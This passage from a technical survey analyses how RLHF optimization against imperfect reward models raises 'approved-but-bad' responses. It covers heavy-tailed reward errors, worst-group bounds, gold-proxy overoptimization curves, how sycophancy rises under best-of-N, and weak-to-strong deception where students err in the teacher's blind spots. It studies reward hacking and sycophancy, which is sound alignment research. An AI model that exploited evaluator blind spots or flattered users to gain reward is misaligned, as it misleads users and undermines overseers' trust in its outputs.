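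A real network in training can exceed this ceiling or stay well below it. Li and colleagues showed this with a two-layer transformer that learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. It was small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer on each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before the transformer was trained against the checker, about 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. Under the ideal policy, that figure would have stayed the same.

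When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, the figure fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, the figure averaged 16.0% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times higher, the shared wrong answer rose about 60 percentage points above its starting level, while the single-problem errors still declined.

All problems use the same parameters, so training makes a wrong answer more likely on other problems each time the checker accepts it on one, and less likely each time the checker rejects it. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the effect of problems sharing a wrong answer almost disappeared.

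These percentages do not carry over to language models, because the network had only about 100,000 parameters and single-problem errors also grew at even higher learning rates. The mechanism may carry over, in which case the odds formula could underestimate the growth of tricks that work on many prompts, such as flattery or a confident tone, and overestimate the growth of isolated mistakes by the evaluator.

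### When an accurate reward model is safe

Training can make approved-but-bad responses more common without lowering average quality, because it also removes bad responses that evaluators dislike. For example, if disliked-and-bad responses fall from 30% to 0% while approved-but-bad responses rise from 1% to 5%, the total share of bad responses falls from 31% to 5%. Whether training does harm overall depends on how much the reward differs from quality, and for which responses.

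In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied how accurate a reward model must be to be safe to optimize. They measure error as the average absolute difference between learned and true reward over the training data, divided by the true reward's range. They measure harm as regret, which is how far a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible policy's, scaled so that the worst policy has a regret of 1. They call a data distribution safe if optimizing every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

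Their reassuring result is that a low enough error always suffices, provided that every possible response has some probability of appearing in the data. For a single prompt and no KL penalty, their sufficient condition reduces to

ε < (probability of the rarest response in the data) · L/√2.

If the rarest response makes up 1% of the data, an average error below 0.07% of the reward range is enough to keep regret within a limit of 0.1. For any fixed penalty strength, a sufficiently accurate reward model also guarantees a policy with less regret than the base policy, unless the base policy was already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty.

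The difficulty is that the permitted error depends on the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a million, the permitted error shrinks to about 7 parts in 100 million. Real language models have vast numbers of possible responses, many far rarer than one in a million. Fluri and colleagues prove that their general condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

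Developers are more likely to have a reward model with a given error than to be able to make that error arbitrarily small. For a fixed permitted average error ε, a data distribution is unsafe if some policy with regret of at least L uses only responses that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can drastically overrate those responses without its average error exceeding ε. Every data distribution is unsafe if there are enough bad policies with no responses in common (at least 100 for ε = 1%), because no dataset can cover them all well.

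In an online summary of the work, Lukas Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Evaluators have probably never judged an answer like that, so a reward model could score it highly and still have a low average error.

A KL penalty does not remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF remains unsafe in their sense if the base policy has, for every prompt, at least one bad response of sufficiently low probability. The odds formula helps to explain this. If a rare group deserves the same reward as everything else, the reward model must overrate its members by ln((1 − s₀)/s₀) points for the group to reach a 50% share at β = 1. The rarer the group, the larger this error must be, but the less it adds to the average error on base responses. At a base share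 of 1%, the reward model must overrate the group by 4.6 points, which adds 0.046 to the average. At one in a million, it must overrate the group by 13.8 points, which adds 0.000014.

All of the negative results concern the worst case. They show that a reward model can have low average error and still be harmful, so low average error does not prove safety. They do not show how likely training is to produce such a model. In practice, neural networks often generalize better than worst-case analysis suggests, as Lukas Fluri acknowledges.

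### Heavy and light tails

The protection a KL penalty gives also depends on how large the rare errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats approval as quality plus error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value increases, so extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

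Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward under the base policy is heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any KL limit, some policy has an average reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit. Their construction raises the total probability of responses that score above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward, since those responses all score more than t.

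Suppose c = 10 and the reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ under the reference policy. At t = 1,000, the policy gives 1% of its probability to responses with rewards above t, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, that share falls to 0.01% and the divergence to 0.0024 nats. If the reward had a light tail, exceeding t with probability e^(−t), the same construction would give a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

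Kwa and colleagues show that if quality is light-tailed and the heavy tail comes from the error, such policies can have an almost unlimited reward while their average quality approaches a value no better than the base policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The policy barely moves in this scenario, so bad responses do not become common, and a tiny share of responses with extremely high scores accounts for the whole gain in reward. For such a reward, the average of e^(βr) is infinite at every positive β, so the odds formula no longer applies.

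The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow under an ordinary KL penalty, and they note that a bounded reward prevents this failure.

Changing the penalty can also help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence of an order above 1, which penalizes large increases in probability more severely. Moving a group from 1% to 50% gives a Rényi divergence of order 2 of 3.23 nats, twice the KL divergence. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in reward to a finite amount. It also shows that the gain from best-of-N grows at most as a power of log N. These results limit how far approval can rise,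 but do not guarantee that quality rises with it.

Kwa and colleagues' reassuring result is a theorem for light-tailed errors. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution, then average quality under the ideal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The result depends heavily on independence, because the weight e^(βr) is the product of e^(β·quality) and e^(β·error), and if error is unrelated to quality, the second factor favours good and bad responses equally.

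Even in this benign case, approved-but-bad responses can become more common for a while. Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution under the base policy. A response counts as approved if its reward exceeds 2 and as bad if its quality is below the base policy's average. The share of approved-but-bad responses rises from 0.31% at the start to 1.26% at β = 1, then falls to 0.83% at β = 2 and 0.10% at β = 3, while average quality rises throughout.

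Reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models, and used one of the two to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards. If a policy produced the best one they found in 1% of its responses, it would gain only about 0.02 points of reward while adding 13.35 nats of KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. These results don't rule out extreme scores that nobody has found yet.

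Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails, but only mediocre responses have any error. Nearly all responses with a high enough reward are then mediocre ones that the evaluator has overrated, and average quality falls back to that of the base policy. An evaluator who judges excellent answers accurately but sometimes overrates ordinary ones would fit this pattern. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains why too much optimization lowered true quality in earlier experiments, even though reward models appear to have light tails.

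## Applying the fixed-data theorems when the minority grows

A reward model learns from comparisons in which approved-but-bad responses are rare, then scores a policy that produces more and more of them. The fixed-data theorems describe the reward model at the start of this process. The works that prove them do not analyze how a policy changes during training, so the deductions below are unpublished inferences from those theorems, with invented examples to show the size of the effects.

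### Guarantees for the worst group

If a model's error is at most ε on every group, its error is at most ε on any mixture of them, even when a policy determines the shares. Suppose a reward model misjudges 5% of ordinary responses and 10% of minority responses. Its overall error is 5.05% when the minority's share is 1% and 7.5% when the share is 50%, and it cannot exceed 10%.

A low average error gives much weaker protection. A reward model that is always right about ordinary responses and always wrong about the minority has an error of 1% when the minority's share is 1%. In the earlier example, where the group has a 2-point reward advantage, the share and the error both reach 80.3% at β = 3. In general, if the share grows from s₀ to s, the average error can grow by a factor of up to s/s₀.

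The guarantee is useful only if the group's definition doesn't depend on the reward model's mistakes. In Waterbirds, bird and background define the groups, and a good classifier can be right about all of them. But if the group consists of the bad responses that a given reward model scores highly, that model is wrong about every member by definition. The group could instead consist of bad responses that people approve of under time pressure, or answers with an error in a step that evaluators rarely check. A reward model trained on better labels could then have a low error on the group.

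Rarity also makes ε hard to measure. The smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56 training images. A reward model that judged 56 minority responses without a mistake could still, at 95% confidence, have an error rate as high as 5.2% on such responses. That would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the overall error if the minority made up 1% of responses, but 2.6 points if it made up 50%.

### When the members of the group change

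The worst-group guarantee assumes that each group's members stay the same, but training usually changes them. Let M be the largest density ratio within the group, meaning the largest factor by which any member's share of the group grows. The group's error can then grow by a factor of at most M, so a bound of ε becomes Mε.

In the earlier example of clumsy and convincing bad responses, suppose the reward model misjudges only the convincing 1%. Its error on the group then rises from 1% under the base policy to 35.5% at β = 1 and 96.8% at β = 2, even though the group as a whole is rarer at β = 1 than before training.

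According to the formula by Shapira and colleagues, best-of-N can make any group at most N times as common. A reward model that misjudges a fraction ε of the base policy's responses therefore misjudges at most a fraction Nε of the selected ones. If ε is 0.1%, the limit is 1.6% for best-of-16, but it is 100% for best-of-1,000 and so no longer restricts the error rate. Under RLHF's ideal policy, M can grow exponentially with β.

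The problem also affects groups defined by prompts. The share of questions from vulnerable users may stay the same throughout training, but the responses to those questions change, and the reward model has to score the responses.

### Labels that record mistaken approval

All of these guarantees measure error against the labels. If evaluators approved of a bad response, its label is wrong, and so is a model that agrees with it. Suppose a reward model judges each response as either good or bad, every label in the minority group is mistaken, and the model disagrees with at most 2% of those labels. Its worst-group error looks low, but it is wrong about the quality of at least 98% of the group.

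Giving such examples more weight makes the problem worse. Suppose a reward model cannot tell 1,000 bad responses apart, and evaluators mistakenly approved 100 of them. Without weights, the reward model learns to predict a 10% chance of approval. If the developer counts each mistaken approval nine times, the prediction rises to 50%. A weight of 99, which would balance a group that makes up 1% of the data against the rest, raises it to 91.7%. Subsampling has a similar effect, because it discards correct rejections and keeps the mistaken approvals.

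Group DRO could be just as harmful. It raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, and a model that correctly rates these responses as bad has a high loss on them because they are labeled good. Group DRO would then push the model away from the correct rating.

The exception is a linear model that separates the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues showed that weights make no difference to such a model. It already fits every mistaken label, so upweighting those labels does no further damage.

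### Large models and a growing minority

The theorem that large models fail on rare groups is less of a concern as the group grows past the theorem's limit of 1 in 2,001, provided the new examples enter the training data with correct labels. In Sagawa and colleagues' simulations, a larger minority reduced the worst-group error of both small and large models.

A reward model that the developer does not retrain gets no such benefit, because its mistakes still reflect the group's old share. If it misjudges two thirds of a group with a 0.05% share, the group adds about 0.03 percentage points to its overall error. If the group's share grows to 50% and the model still misjudges two thirds of it, the group adds about 33 points.

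The simulated groups also differed only in whether the misleading feature matched the label. Sagawa and colleagues point out that real groups can differ in other ways, such as having noisier labels. A larger sample of approved-but-bad responses might therefore help less than the simulations suggest, even if the labels are right on average.

### Moving the shares in the weak-to-strong theorem

The theorem by Liu and colleagues has separate shares for the teacher's labelled data (η_ℓ), the student's unlabelled data (η_u) and the test data (η_t), so it is possible to move them one at a time. Take a teacher with η_ℓ = 0.05 and p_T = 3, and let the separation between the groups, ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ², be 10. Let Ξ = 0, so that the student lacks the group features on which the teacher's mistakes depend. In units of σ_y²γ_z, and without the small finite-sample term, the published formulas give

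- teacher's error: 3 + 10(η_t − 0.05)²
- student's error: 1 + 10(η_u − 0.05)².

This student is equally accurate on both groups, so its error does not depend on the test share. With a 2-point reward advantage, the ideal policy would raise the minority's share from 5% to 50% at β ≈ 1.5.

| What has changed | Teacher, published | Student, published | Teacher, corrected | Student, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
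| Nothing: all shares are 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Test share rises to 0.5 | 5.03 | 1 | 5.75 | 1 |
| Student also retrains on data with a share of 0.5, using the old teacher's labels | 5.03 | 3.03 | 5.75 | 2.37 |
| Teacher also learns from new, unbiased labels at a share of 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The corrected columns are for a student whose features do not distinguish the groups, and they fix a step in the proof that uses η² where it should use η. The error on a balanced test should be the average of the errors on the two groups. The published formula gives the teacher an error of 3.03 on the majority alone and 12.03 on the minority alone, which average 7.53, but it gives 5.03 on the balanced test. With the correction, the group errors are 2.69 and 8.80, and the balanced error is their average, 5.75.

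In both versions, the student tolerates drift in the data it has to judge, but retraining it on the drifted data with old labels makes it worse, because half of those labels are for responses of a kind the teacher rarely saw. The retrained student still has a lower error than its teacher, whose error on the same test is 5.03 or 5.75, depending on the version.

A developer who refreshes a reward model on the policy's latest responses could be in either of the last two rows. If an older model labels those responses, the refresh may do harm. New judgements from people who are right on average would undo that harm.

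### Why the calculation may not describe a real policy

Ξ = 0 is the most favourable case. If student and teacher encode the groups identically, the student copies the teacher's mistakes, and in the published formula its error rises from 3 to 5.03 as soon as the test share moves, with or without retraining. The finite-sample term can also reintroduce some sensitivity. For Ξ = 0 it equals

ν_z(p_T − 1)(p_S + (η_t − η_u)²‖μ_S‖²/σ_ξ²),

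where ν_z is small when pseudolabels are plentiful. With ν_z = 0.05, p_S = 2 and the groups equally far apart in the student's features, drift in the test share alone raises this term from 0.2 to 0.4.

Liu and colleagues state the theorem for η_ℓ and η_u up to one half, and only the test share can go up to 1. However, approved-but-bad responses can become the majority, as they do at β = 3 in the earlier example. The algebra does not seem to need the limit, but using the formula beyond it is an extrapolation. The theorem also assumes that both groups have the same distribution of core features throughout, whereas a policy that seeks reward changes the content of its responses as well as their group.

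A more serious gap is that the theorem concerns average prediction error, while optimizing a policy favors responses whose predicted reward is too high, so a student with low average error can still have exploitable mistakes. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared error is 1, but the response it scores highest is overrated by about 2.5 on average.

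The theorem also does not account for systematic rater error. Suppose evaluators overrate every minority response by b points. A model that reproduces their judgements perfectly then has a mean squared error of η_t·b², which grows tenfold when the minority share η_t rises from 5% to 50%. This kind of error is central to approved-but-bad responses, so the student's stable error of 1 offers little reassurance about them.

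### A precedent in which the minority shrinks

Fairness research has already studied groups whose share of the data changes in response to the learner. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a service, such as a speech recognizer, that retrains on data from its users. People with an uncommon accent get worse results, so more of them leave. The next model is trained on less data from them and serves them even worse.

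In each round, group k has λ_k users and the current model θ gives them an average loss of R_k(θ). A fraction ν(R_k) of them stay, where ν falls as the loss rises, and b_k new users arrive:

next λ_k = λ_k · ν(R_k(θ)) + b_k.

The group's share α_k is λ_k divided by the total number of users.

Equal treatment can be unstable under these dynamics. In one example, a model predicts a single number for two groups, whose correct values are −1 and 1. The loss is the squared distance from the correct value, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay. When the groups are the same size, a prediction of 0 is equally accurate for both, but a small difference in size grows by about 10% per round until the prediction favours one group. In a classification simulation, both groups started with 1,000 users and high accuracy. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, one group had almost disappeared from the data.

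The proposed remedy needs no group labels. It minimizes the highest average loss over every distribution within a χ² divergence of r from the training data. The χ² divergence is the average, over those data, of (density ratio − 1)². Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a minority with share α lies within the radius

r = (1/α − 1)²,

so the robust loss is an upper bound on that group's loss. For a group with a 1% share, the radius is 99² = 9,801.

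This is larger than necessary, because no response can be more than 1/α times as common in the group as in the whole dataset. That limits the divergence to 1/α − 1, or 99 for a 1% group. The bound can be very pessimistic at either radius. If a classifier errs on 1% of the data, those errors could make up an entire 1% group, so its robust error at a radius of 99 is 100%. At a radius of 9,801, an error rate of about 1 in 9,802 is enough to make the robust error 100%.

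Robust training nevertheless worked well in the trials. In the classification simulation, it kept accuracy at about 80%, while ordinary training began to fail the minority after about 300 rounds in most runs. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text autocompletion, with tweets in African-American English as the minority. They simulated the dynamics using feedback from 1,000 crowdworkers. Robust training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%.

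Robust training must keep the minority's loss low enough for new users to replace those who leave if it is to protect later rounds too. For example, suppose a group's retention is one minus its error rate, no group retains more than 90% of its users, and 20% of new users belong to the minority. If the minority's share starts above 10% and the total number of users is at most ten times the number of arrivals, the theorem guarantees that the share stays above 10% as long as the minority's error is at most 20%.

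Feedback has the opposite effect on approved-but-bad responses. The reward model scores them too highly, so training makes them more common and examples of them easier to find. The lower limit on the share, which Hashimoto and colleagues have to secure, then holds automatically. As the share rises from 1% to 50%, the published radius falls from 9,801 to 1. But more examples only help if someone labels them correctly. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can look just like a minority group, and mistaken approvals pose the same problem for a method that emphasizes high losses.

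Their original pattern does fit good responses that people dislike, such as unwelcome corrections. The reward model scores these responses too low and the policy stops producing them, so later rounds of comparisons contain fewer examples that could correct the reward model.

A robust bound computed before training can also cover some growth. Moving a group from 1% to 50% has a χ² divergence of about 24, well within both radii, 99 and 9,801. In the example with a few convincing responses, the ideal policy at β = 3 has a divergence of about 2,000. Only the larger radius covers this within-group shift, and it gives a more pessimistic bound. No radius covers a kind of response that was absent from the original data.

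### Data that react to the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of predictions that influence the data. In its opening example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) denotes the distribution that results from deploying model θ. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists the shrinking-minority model as a special case. RLHF with repeated rounds of feedback also fits the theory if θ is the reward model and D(θ) is the distribution of evaluators' judgements of the policy trained against it.

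Another special case, strategic classification, closely resembles the problem of approved-but-bad responses. Loan applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, while their chance of default stays the same. A policy can likewise make its answers more assertive without making them more correct.

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which repeated retraining reaches such a point. Suppose that changing the model's parameters by one unit moves the data by at most κ, that the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most B, and that the loss has curvature of at least c. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most κB/c. If κ < c/B, this factor is less than 1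 and the models converge to a single stable one.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. In one example, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever.

Strong optimization makes the condition on κ harder to meet. If two reward models differ by at most 0.1 points on every response, the odds between any two responses under their ideal policies can differ by a factor of up to e^(0.2β), which is 1.2 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 10. So under strong optimization, small corrections to the reward model can cause large changes in the data. Neural networks also generally violate the curvature condition.

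Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a newer result that needs no conditions on how the data react. It applies to no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Choosing at random among the successive models that such an algorithm produces is approximately stable, and the approximation improves with time. In the alternating example, a mixture of predictions just above and just below ½ is nearly stable, although no single prediction is. Gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm for suitable convex losses, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks in general.

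Stability is little evidence of quality. *Performative Prediction* distinguishes stable models from optimal ones, which have the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that deploying it would produce. Even an optimal model can be undesirable. Suppose a policy produces only flattering answers and evaluators approve of every one. A reward model that predicts this approval perfectly has zero loss, so it is both stable and optimal, however bad the answers are.

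*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) combines this theory with robust training. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* also cites earlier findings that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize models retrained on generated text. The corresponding safeguard in RLHF would be new judgements of quality, because more approval from the same evaluators could stabilize their mistakes.

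### Which results carry over

| Result for fixed data | When the minority grows | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Error on any mixture is at most the highest group error | Survives | Each group keeps the same members, and the labels are correct |
| Weights do not change the max-margin classifier | Survives | The model is linear and separates the training data |
| Worst-group bound of ε when the group's members change | Survives with conditions | The bound becomes Mε, which is useless if M is large |
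| Large models can fail on a rare group | Survives with conditions | It still describes a fixed reward model; retraining on correctly labelled minority examples can remove the problem |
| The student outperforms its teacher | Survives with conditions | Label errors are random, the models encode the groups differently, and η_u is at most ½ |
| Robust training limits the loss of unknown groups | Survives with conditions | The new data stay within the chosen radius, and the labels are correct |
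| Retraining converges to a stable model | Survives with conditions | The data react weakly and the loss is smooth and strongly convex |
| A low average error stays low | Fails | It can grow in proportion to the minority's share |
| Giving the minority more weight reduces its error | Fails if the labels record mistaken approval | The model learns the evaluators' mistake more strongly |
| More labels eventually remove the error | Fails if evaluators are systematically wrong | More labels only measure their bias more precisely |
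| A student with low prediction error is safe to optimize against | Never guaranteed by the theorem | A policy seeks out the responses that the student overrates |

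## Simulations in which true quality is known

To measure how far approval and quality diverge during training, researchers need to know the quality of every response the policy produces. Having people carefully judge every response would be too expensive, so researchers treat one score as true quality, train the policy on a different score, and compare the two as optimization pressure rises.

### A reward model in place of people

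Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the method for this work in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized policies against the proxies.

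The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and set the base policy's gold score to zero. The gold score then followed these curves, where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method:

- best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Reinforcement learning therefore uses more KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the policy and to make it worse, so the same KL divergence can mean very different amounts of optimization under the two methods.

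Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and b changed smoothly with their size. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially if the added ones were new, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies.

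At a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, so its effect on quality resembled that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

If the proxies' errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would not have fallen. The decline therefore fits Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that error depends on quality.

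This design treats the gold model's scores as the truth, including its mistakes. If the gold model overrates confident wrong answers, as people may, a policy that learns to produce them will raise both scores, and the curves will show no problem. The experiment measures the harm from learning imperfectly from the labels, but not the harm from errors in the labels.

### Other methods and other curves

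Some newer methods fit the policy directly to the comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of them, including the popular direct preference optimization (DPO). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of the gold score, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

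With all three methods, quality again rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the largest models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest models began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one method, IPO. This is consistent with the earlier finding that policy size made little difference to overoptimization, because here the policy also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models had held up better.

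Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the hump. Rafailov and colleagues also found that, for DPO and one of the other methods, a model's accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. Smaller models relied more on length, which is an easy feature to learn, but penalizing length did not remove the hump.

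An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-N selection with it does no harm. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning learned the surface features that its proxy rewarded. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

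Quality won't necessarily keep falling after it passes a peak, either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) states a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as optimization increases. The theorem requires only that true reward be bounded, which is not enough. Suppose four responses have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true qualities of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and base probabilities in the ratio 1 : e^(−3) : e^(−12) : e^(−27). Under the ideal policy, average quality is 0.05 at β = 0, 0.91 at β = 6, 0.09 at β = 12 and 0.95 at β = 18.

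### How much optimization the data can support

Developers would like to know how far they can safely optimize against a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study a simplified version of this problem. The quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the base policy chooses among them without knowing their quality. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, average quality can rise by at most

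σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Each part of the minimum is a separate limit. The limit from K arises because a policy that stays close to a blind one can't reliably pick the very best responses. The other arises because the comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. A budget smaller than about ln(pM) leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors.

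Ten times as many comparisons raise the recommended budget by only 2.3 nats. If pM rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the data limit on the gain rises from 3.9σ to 4.5σ.

The theorem explains why quality stops rising but not why it falls. Aouad and colleagues show that the bound is nearly achievable using a construction in which the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons, so optimizing it harder never lowers average quality. The labels come from true quality, sometimes with random noise, so the theorem does not cover consistently biased evaluators.

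Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the gold scores and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln M) plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln M, 80.3% for one in √M, and 57.1% for a straight line.

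The advantage over ln M was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies. Diminishing returns from data are therefore well supported, but the precise formula less so. The pattern held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The peaks show how much quality improved, but don't directly test whether ln(pM) is a safe budget for training a policy.

### Sycophancy as pressure rises

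Average quality does not show how common a particular kind of bad response has become. Shapira and colleagues measured this for sycophancy, using public reward models trained on human preferences. Their prompts came from factual question sets, and in each the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's previous answer.

For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user's view in 64 and to correct the user in the other 64. Reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters then scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer.

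The theory predicts that weak optimization will increase sycophancy on those prompts and reduce it on the rest. To test this, Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by which kind of response scored higher, then applied best-of-N to a model that had not influenced the division. As N grew, its sycophancy rate rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This suggests that a few exceptionally high-scoring responses did not often reverse the trend as selection became stronger.

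A version of the same model that had also been trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. That comparison is less controlled, because it uses a finished public model, whereas the researchers ran the best-of-N selection themselves.

Sycophancy can rise overall even if the reward model scores correction higher than agreement on most prompts. Suppose the base policy is sycophantic 20% of the time on every prompt, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point higher on 35% of prompts and correction 1 point higher on the other 65%.

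| β | Sycophancy where agreement scores higher | Sycophancy where correction scores higher | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40.5% | 8.4% | 19.6% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 3.3% | 24.8% |
| 3 | 83.4% | 1.2% | 30.0% |

At β = 1 the overall rate of sycophancy has barely changed, although it has doubled on more than a third of the prompts. Under very strong optimization the overall rate approaches 35%, the proportion of prompts on which agreement scores higher.

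The measured 30–40% is an imperfect estimate of how often reward models prefer agreement to truth. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles, such as a more encouraging tone, and that the reward models may have responded to those differences. Agreement was also not always an error, since one of the listed templates has the user suggest the correct answer and one example prompt asks for the model's favourite colour. Because the researchers fixed the split at 64 to 64, the percentage does not measure how often a model agrees with false beliefs in ordinary use.

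### Mistakes where the teacher is unsure

A strong student might make its mistakes mainly where a weak teacher can't catch them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (*Super(ficial)-Alignment*, 2025) looked for this pattern, which they call weak-to-strong deception. They trained a weak model on 4,000 correctly labelled comparisons to pick the less harmful of two responses. The weak model then labelled another 4,000 comparisons to train a stronger student.

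The researchers trained each student once on these labels alone and once with a conflicting goal added. The conflict was either a direct reward for harmful predictions or 4,000 comparisons about helpfulness. They then took the test examples that the student got right without the conflict and wrong with it. The deception score is the fraction of these examples where a strong model, after training on correct labels, gives the correct answer at least 75% confidence and the weak model, trained the same way, does not.

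When the students were reward models, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the weakest teacher. The scores rose as the gap between teacher and student widened. Results were similar when the students were policies trained directly on preferences. Passing the labels through a model of intermediate strength lowered the scores, but keeping only the teacher's correct, confident labels did not.

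A student can get a high score without trying to deceive anyone. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes the effect as overfitting to the teacher's noisy labels, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted when all the labels were correct. A simpler account is that the teacher gives little or no useful guidance where it is unsure, so it does the least there to counter a conflicting goal.

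The scores rose faster than the proportion of examples that only the strong model knew, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that stronger students are more prone to deception. But a student whose errors follow the teacher's uncertainty could produce the same trend. The researchers also found higher scores for stronger students without a conflicting goal, and acknowledged that they could not distinguish active deception from a concentration of wrong labels among those examples.

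Their experiments did not include reinforcement learning. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) later added it, testing four combinations of training methods on two sets of safety-related preferences. They measured the fraction of the student's errors that were confident mistakes on examples where the teacher was nearly undecided. Of the quantities they examined, the variance of the student's confidence scores was most strongly associated with this fraction. Part of that association may be arithmetic, because a model with more extreme confidence scores can be confidently wrong on more examples.

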